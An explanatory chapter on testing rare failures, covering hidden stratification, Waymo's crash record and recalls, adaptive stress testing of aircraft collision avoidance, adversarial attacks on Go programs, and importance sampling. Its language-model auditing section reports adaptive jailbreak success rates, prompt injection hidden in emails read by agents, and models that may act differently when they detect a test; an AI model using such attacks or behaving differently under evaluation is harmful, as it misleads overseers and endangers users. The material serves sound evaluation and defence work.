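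This approach works only if someone has identified the groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, uses the term hidden stratification for cases where nobody has. One of its examples is a network that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The network's score, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it, was 0.87 overall. But most of the positive X-rays showed patients who already had a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The score was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain, who most need a diagnosis. The dataset had no label for chest drains, so a radiologist had to label them.

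Automatic slice discovery tries to find such groups without group labels. Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model that gives images and their written descriptions similar lists. It then looks for clusters of images with similar appearances, true labels and network predictions. For example, a cluster of positive X-rays that the network classifies as negative is a candidate slice. Finally, Domino looks for the phrase whose numbers are closest to the cluster's, which gives a person a description to check. In tests on 1,235 slices whose errors the researchers already knew about, Domino found 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

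### The cost of looking at many slices

Each slice has fewer tests than the full set, so its failure rate is less certain. If 1,000 tests without a failure are divided evenly into 20 slices, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% overall but about 6% in each slice. In Li and colleagues' results, the standard error for Claude Opus 5 was 1.9 points overall and around 4 points in each line of business. Running each task more times would have done little to reduce the standard error in each line of business, because each had only about 100 tasks.

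The lowest of many noisy scores is, on average, lower than the true accuracy of the worst slice. If a policy is 90% accurate in each of 20 slices and each slice has 50 tests, the worst slice will score about 81% on average, purely by chance. Scoring a policy on more slices tends to lower its measured worst-slice accuracy for this reason alone, so comparing two policies requires using the same slices for both.

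Searching more slices produces more false discoveries. If a tester checks 1,000 slices at the usual 5% significance level and none is worse than average, about 50 will still look worse. If 20 of the 1,000 really are bad and the test detects 80% of them, it will flag 16 bad slices and about 49 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the flags will be false.

The simplest remedy is to test the flagged slices again on new data. At the same 5% level, about 13 of the bad slices and only two or three of the harmless ones would be flagged twice. A stricter threshold also removes false discoveries, but it misses more of the bad slices, especially small ones. If a failure would be severe, a tester may reasonably investigate a slice even without a statistically significant result. For example, if a car nearly hits one child at a school bus, that is reason enough to look at how it handles school buses.

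### Waymo's average record

Waymo is an unusually well-documented example of a policy with a good average and repeated failures of particular kinds. It compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the benchmark (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer causing any injury (about 180 instead of just over 1,000).

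The reduction in injury crashes varied by crash type and city. There were 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. By city, the reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, makes its own comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, leaving out trivial bumps. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the four cities, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the reduction to 67%.

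The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes over that distance are compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Crashes with cyclists were another exception in the IIHS study, at 19% above the human rate, but there were only three. In Waymo's larger dataset, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% below the benchmark.

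The measured safety advantage of driverless cars depends heavily on the human benchmark, which is an estimate and can vary a great deal. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, calculated by Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for injuries not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure includes neither adjustment and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco was 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure.

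Teoh and colleagues also note that almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. They add that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and warn that beating those rates does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the study. Both comparisons also leave freeways out of the human benchmark, so they don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers there.

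### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

Waymo gave the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. Together, the feature and the new predictions sometimes made the software treat a car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction and move it forward. All 3,067 vehicles received the release, and Waymo installed a correction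 between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles.

Austin's school district counted more violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites a letter in which the district listed 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the correction. Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

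The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In the investigators' account, the prediction error from the recall played no part, so correcting it could not have prevented this violation. A slice such as "stopped school buses" groups failures by situation, so it can contain failures with different causes.

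On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier remedy had stopped them from running school bus stop signs. The agency opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

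Most of the incidents happened after the remedy, but the remedy may still have reduced the violation rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the remedy lasted almost a year, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled over that time. The rate could therefore have fallen by well over half with most of the incidents still occurring in the later period. The later incidents do show that the remedy did not eliminate the behaviour. The best measure would be violations per stopped school bus encountered, since cars meet hardly any stopped school buses at night or in the summer holidays.

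### Closed lanes, hand signals, floods and a power cut

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) reports one entry into a closed construction zone near Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars running identical software made the same mistake at the same closure several times in a day, so these 13 entries are closer to three independent observations.

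Waymo suspended its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, a rule that was sensible in most situations could override a more important one.

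Freeway service resumed in the summer, but the problem returned. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the next filing, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a recall on 19 November but was still developing a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

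A second recall on the same day concerned police hand signals. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the car pulled forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Both recalls covered the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

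Waymo responded differently to flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an interim remedy that left the driving software unchanged and used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. This keeps the policy out of dangerous situations only as well as the company can predict where the water will be. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from November, describes the company as still working on a technical solution.

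The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows how failures can cluster in time. Head Topics reports that Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. A single dark traffic light would have caused little trouble. Crash statistics do not count stalled cars, so this failure does not affect Waymo's average crash rate.

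### Two readings of the same record

One reading of this record is that the average should take priority, because it measures how many people are hurt. Waymo (2026) estimates that at four million miles a week its cars prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. The company quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who considers the mileage large enough for direct comparison with human drivers and finds the agreement between cities reassuring. Neither the school-bus recall nor the closed-lane recall involved a reported collision. If Waymo's benchmark is about right and its passengers would otherwise travel in cars with human drivers, withdrawing the fleet until every known fault is fixed would cause more serious injuries than it prevented. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit would shrink, and could reverse, if robotaxis increase traffic.

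The other reading is that the average hides repeated failures of one kind. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that beating the average human driver is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen hold that a car must respect certain limits as well as reduce total risk. On this view, a lower total does not excuse a company for shifting risk onto pedestrians or children, for driving that would be negligent in a person, or for leaving a known dangerous fault in place. Similarly, a human driver who kept passing stopped school buses could not defend doing so by pointing to a good record at intersections.

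The lack of collisions at school buses is also weak evidence that passing them is nearly harmless. The Straits Times reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 25 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 11% per violation. The true rate is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for a child while passing a bus, but 25 cases are too few to show this.

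The average is the better guide to whether the cars should be on the road at all, while the slices are more useful for deciding where and when they should drive. On surface streets, the evidence that they should be on the road is strong. Austin's school district asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the road for a few hours on school days. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was driving during those hours. Keeping the cars off the road then would have prevented most encounters with school buses and given up a small part of the benefit.

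Operators that impose restrictions of this kind must then decide when to lift them. Waymo's freeway service returned in the summer of 2026 and had problems again by October. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters, an operator would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Collecting these through ordinary driving would be slow, and the fleet could repeat the failure in the meantime.

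## Stress testing by searching for failures

A stress test runs a policy in situations chosen because the policy may fail in them. In a simulator, an operator can create closed lanes and stopped school buses and vary the details until the policy fails. A search algorithm can also choose the situations, using the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

Showing that a policy can fail, finding its most likely failure and estimating how often it fails are separate tasks. One example is enough to show that it can fail. Finding the most likely failure requires a search that compares failures by probability. The failure rate is the total probability of all failures, including any the search missed. Suppose a car's most likely crash has a probability of one in a million per trip, and a million other possible crashes each have a probability of one in a billion. The crash rate is then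 about one in 1,000, and the most likely crash accounts for only about a thousandth of it.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely failure. The method needs a simulator that contains both the policy and its surroundings. At each time step, the simulator applies a disturbance, a chance event such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. An ordinary simulation draws disturbances at random from a model $p(x \mid s)$, which gives the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$, but in adaptive stress testing a second policy, the adversary, chooses them.

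The adversary learns from a reward with three parts:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end of a run, if the policy failed} \\ -d & \text{at the end of a run, if it did not} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. Without $d$, all safe runs would get the same final reward, and the adversary would have little to guide it towards its first failure.

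The log-probability term keeps the failures plausible. If disturbances are independent, the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of their log-probabilities. The adversary gets the same bonus for every failure, so it scores highest with the most probable sequence that causes one. Suppose three disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, would make a car crash. So would an oncoming driver swerving into its lane at the last moment, which has a probability of one in a million. The three disturbances add $3 \ln 0.1 = -6.9$ to the score and the swerve adds $\ln 10^{-6} = -13.8$, so the search favors the three disturbances. Without this term, it might return the swerve, which no car could avoid. The bonus must be large compared with these penalties, or the adversary would score highest by choosing ordinary disturbances that cause no failure.

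Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to look for failures. Each branch of the tree is a choice of disturbance. Each iteration follows the branches with the best results so far, with some preference for rarely tried ones, then adds a new branch and finishes the run with random disturbances. It then uses the total reward to update the estimated value of every branch it followed.

The aircraft software under test did not expose its internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to a promising point by replaying the seeds that led there.

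### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the existing system that tells pilots on converging paths to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

The search started from 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. It ran 2,000 iterations on each and found a near collision in 18 of them. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In a separate test with three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

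The 18% is far higher than the failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near collision in roughly one in 5,700 of about six million ordinary simulations of encounters from the same model. The search found near collisions more often because it chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause them. It also gives each failure a likelihood, such as $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one encounter, but this is a probability density, so it helps to rank failures and cannot be read as a chance per flight.

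Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one case with three aircraft, all received conflicting messages and then the same instruction to climb, so they kept closing in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

Other failures were barely realistic. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Real pilots rarely do this, and the simulator exaggerated the risk because it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. Changing ACAS X to prevent such cases would produce more alerts in normal flight. The log-probability term can only make failures as realistic as the simulator's probabilities.

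A simulator can also leave out real failures. This one had noiseless sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so no search could have found a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the advice. Testers can check a failure found in simulation by recreating it on a test track or with real equipment. For failures the simulator cannot produce, they need other evidence, such as incident reports.

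The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting encounters and found near collisions that only ACAS X suffered in 10 of them. When they reversed the search, they found near collisions that only TCAS suffered in 22. A similar comparison of Waymo's old and new software might have caught the school bus fault that its August 2025 release introduced, if the simulator included school buses.

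### When the search finds nothing

The search found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues note that there may have been none to find, or the search may have missed one. The rule of three does not apply because the runs are not independent draws from the situations of interest. A search may spend most of its runs on small variations of one scenario.

A coverage measure gives the share of possible situations that a test has included. Covering every combination is rarely possible. Ten features of a scenario with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and a million runs would cover at most 0.01% of them. Covering every *pair* of values is much easier, because there are only 4,500 pairs and fewer than 200 well-chosen runs can include them all. Those runs would reveal any failure that two values always cause together, but they could miss one that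 needs a third. They also cover only the features that someone thought to list. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, an error that a list of road and weather conditions would not have included.

Another check is to plant known faults in the policy and see how many the search finds. If a search then finds no other faults, that is stronger evidence that the policy has few of them when the same method found nine of ten planted faults than when it found two. However, real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

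Stress tests can also search for many different kinds of failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for game situations that expose weaknesses in multi-agent policies. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories. In stress testing, the "best" example is the worst failure, and an empty category means the search found no failure of that kind.

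### Superhuman Go programs

Realism is less of a problem in Go, where a simulator can reproduce the rules exactly and any legal sequence of moves can occur in a real game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary over many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights.

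A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. The second adversary drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring.

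The ring attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a level at which it is much stronger than any human, the attack still won 95.7% of games. It won 72% even when KataGo used ten million steps. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversaries lose to amateur Go players. Human experts can learn the ring attack and use it unaided against several superhuman programs. KataGo's results against strong players did not reveal this weakness.

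How often KataGo fails in this way depends on the opponent. Players who don't know the ring attack will rarely set it up, but those who do can try it in every game. A log-probability term would be misleading for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can choose moves that ordinary players almost never make. The amount of computing needed to find a reliable attack is a more useful measure, and the Go researchers report it as a share of the computing used to train KataGo.

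### Repairing the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Games lost to the original ring adversary | Games lost to a new ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 steps |
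| A different type of network | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer had begun starting a small fraction of the program's training games from the hand-made positions. The new adversary in the table beat the version from December 2023. This version defended better with more search, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the adversary won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 steps. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps.

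The nine rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat all eight earlier adversaries but often lost to the ninth. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps. At 4,096 steps that adversary won only 4% of games, so the training had made the program harder to attack. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many the program could learn from.

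The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a long ring. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack still worked, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play training, in which a program practises against copies of itself that share its weaknesses.

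These results are strong evidence that fixing known failures can leave their cause in place. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who understood one could defend against the others almost as easily. The defended programs learned to handle the variants they had seen and kept losing to new ones. Similarly, Waymo's cars again drove into closed freeway lanes after a recall for driving into roadworks, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

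In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the combined network lost 24% of them to the original adversary, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the combined network. KataGo's training on ring positions had also looked perfect against the original adversary.

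Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach in a different two-player game. Policies trained with two-player methods, including population-based ones, were generally harder to exploit than one trained with a single-player method. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

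In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. The match is evidence about KataGo's general strength but provides little evidence about the ring attack. KataGo also gained a transformer network in 2026, which gives significantly stronger analysis according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Stronger play alone is not evidence that the weakness has gone, because the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained reached the level of top human players with enough search and still lost most of its games to the ring adversary.

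### Search on robot policies

*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) searches for scene changes that make simulated robot arms fail at tasks such as stacking and pushing. Its adversary chooses from 20 changes, such as making the table red or blue, and receives a reward of 1,000 if the robot fails and a small penalty if the robot succeeds. The reward has no term for how common each change is, so a failure in a rare scene counts as much as one in an ordinary scene.

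After training, the adversary assigns each of the 20 changes a probability of being chosen. Sagar and Senanayake interpret this as the probability that the robot fails after that change, but the 20 probabilities always add up to 1. Each change could get 5% whether the robot fails after it every time or once in 100 attempts. So at best, the numbers show which changes are worse for a given robot. They can also exaggerate the differences. If a robot fails 90% of the time with a red table and 80% with a blue one, an adversary that maximises its reward will choose the red table almost every time.

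With only 20 changes, testers could try each one 300 times. These 6,000 runs would give an estimate of the failure rate for every change, with a standard error of at most three percentage points. Search is more useful when there are too many combinations of changes to try them all.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) used software agents to attack and repair two simulated robots over eight generations. The robots were a car driving 60 metres along a clear road and a humanoid walking three metres on flat ground. New attacks defeated earlier repairs, later repairs restored some of the lost performance, and a few failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attacks had begun to target the defence itself.

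The humanoid experiment also ran each attack with no defence in place and excluded attacks that caused no disruption, since these would have counted as successes for the defence. But each robot had only one eight-generation run, so the experiment cannot show how often the defence would be ahead at the end of this sequence of attack and repair.

### Automated auditing of language models

Automated audits apply the same kind of search to language models. One model writes a prompt or a longer scenario, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the response. The first model can then use the grade to improve its next attempt. The prompts correspond to the disturbances in adaptive stress testing, and the grade works like a miss distance.

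In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts that disguised harmful requests without adapting to the model succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while attacks that learned from earlier attempts did far better. The overall success rate was 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1, so an audit's results for one version may not hold for the next.

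One type of adaptive attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 8.75% of all cases, compared with 5.02% for Fable 5. Part of this rise came from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It answered 76% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the attack success rates were closer, at 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so auditors also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

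Developers can train on the attacks that a search finds. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The success rate of an outside attack that writes readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, while that of another kind of attack fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training had concentrated on readable prompts, so it seems to have protected the model best against attacks similar to those used in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine learning security, describes this as a general problem with such defences, which respond to particular attacks and usually give little protection against others.

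*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It rewrites the hidden instructions until some get past the defence. Training a detector on these examples helps only until the search runs again. The strongest defences it tested restricted where the agent could get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent making a payment might accept an account number only from its user. This blocks a class of attacks regardless of wording.

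A search can also exploit the grader's mistakes. False flags can outnumber real failures even in an ordinary test, and an attacking model that learns from the grades may produce them even more often because it is rewarded for them. A person, or a second grader that the search has not used, should check the failures that the search reports.

Realism is harder to judge for prompts than for aircraft. To find failures that ordinary users might encounter, an audit could include a log-probability term from a model fitted to real prompts. Without one, the search may favour contrived scenarios that no user would write. The tested model may also detect that such a scenario is a test and behave differently. For deliberate attacks, as in Go, the number of attempts and the effort each one takes matter more than how common the prompt is.

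An audit's success rate depends on which harmful requests it includes and how many attempts it allows. Some audits do not aim to measure a rate. *AutoDojo* reports results without confidence intervals, on the grounds that a single success is enough to show what a realistic attacker can do. Such a result shows that a defence can fail, but a company cannot use it to estimate how many of next month's conversations will go wrong.

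A search can help estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how much more often the search chose each disturbance than the disturbance would occur naturally. *Adaptive Algorithms for Efficient Risk Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Kim, 2022) adapted Monte Carlo tree search for this purpose. In a driving simulator, the method estimated a driving policy's value at risk and CVaR and found some of the policy's failures.

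## Estimating failure rates by importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from a targeted test. The tester draws tasks from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then gives less weight to failures on tasks that were more heavily oversampled.

### The estimator

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of task $x$ under the test distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. The tester draws $n$ tasks from $Q$, runs the policy once on each, and records $c_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure has a weight of $P(x_i)/Q(x_i)$, and the estimate is the average over all runs:

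$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

If the proposal makes a task 100 times as common as it naturally is, a failure on that task counts as one hundredth of a failure.

To see why this gives the right answer on average, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails on task $x$. The expected contribution of one run is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p.$$

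$Q$ cancels, so the estimate is unbiased as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every task on which the policy can fail. If $Q$ is zero for some of those tasks, the sum leaves them out, and the estimate stays too low no matter how many runs the tester adds.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, 20% of runs under the proposal fail, and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. In 500 runs, the tester can expect about 100 failures, which give an estimate of $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.8/100}$, or about 9%. Plain sampling would produce 0.05 failures on average in 500 runs and would need 1.25 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

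Equal weights are what make this example so favourable. In general, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\bar W}{p}-1\right)},$$

where $\bar W$ is the average weight of the failures that would occur under the test distribution. In the example, $\bar W$ is five times $p$. In plain sampling every weight is 1, which gives back the earlier formula, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. A proposal can make failures very common and still do badly if a few kinds of failure keep very large weights.

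### The ideal proposal

If every task either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal draws only the failing tasks, in their natural proportions. Every run then fails and has weight $p$, so a single run gives $p$ without error. But building this proposal requires knowing which tasks fail and how common they are, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Practical methods therefore approximate the ideal proposal.

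When chance also affects the outcome, Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal draws each task in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time on half of all tasks and 0.01% of the time on the other half. The square-root rule draws the first kind of task ten times as often as the second and cuts the variance by 40% compared with plain sampling. Drawing tasks in proportion to $P(x)f(x)$ instead, a ratio of 100 to 1, gives no improvement over plain sampling, because the rare failures on the second kind then have very large weights.

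### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

To use the square-root rule, a tester needs an estimate of $f(x)$ for each task. A policy that rarely fails provides few examples of failure from which a neural network could learn this estimate, so Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in the policy's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Their predictor takes a task, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, and outputs a probability of failure. To get estimates for the finished policy, the tester inputs that policy's stage of training. The predictor needed no extra runs because its training data already existed.

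The predictor can misjudge how often the finished policy fails and still be useful. If it overestimates every failure probability tenfold, the proposal stays the same, since only the ratios between the tasks' predicted probabilities matter.

To draw from the proposal, the tester draws a task from the test distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted failure probability. A task with a predicted failure probability of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with 0.01% has a 1% chance. Discarding tasks adds almost no work, because most of the work is running the policy.

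Uesato and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to drive around a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. In the other, the humanoid mentioned earlier had to stay standing from a random starting pose. They first used the predictor only to *find* failures, by repeatedly drawing 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses and running the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk. They tested five policies on each task, and the table gives medians.

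| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in finding a failure | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving in estimating the rate | 14-fold | 34-fold |

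Here, estimating the failure rate means getting within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller than for finding failures, because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure. They still matter, since plain sampling needed more episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate than the 300,000 used to train it.

The estimates also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of plain sampling, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so there was no way to rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor failed less than a third as often as one chosen by plain sampling. The last version saved was not the most reliable.

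A simpler method reran the tasks that had caused failures during training, most recent first. It often beat plain sampling, but for one humanoid policy it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle all those tasks and still failed on others.

### Changing events during an episode

Uesato and colleagues change only how an episode starts, but many accidents depend on what happens later, such as another driver braking at the wrong moment. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary change the probabilities of events at every time step, much as adaptive stress testing does. The weight of an episode is then the product of the probability ratios at each step. A minimum probability for each event keeps any single ratio from growing too large.

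In a small grid world where an agent failed about four times in 1,000, importance sampling converged to the correct failure rate after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The reduction in time steps was smaller, about ninefold, because the episodes generated by importance sampling were longer.

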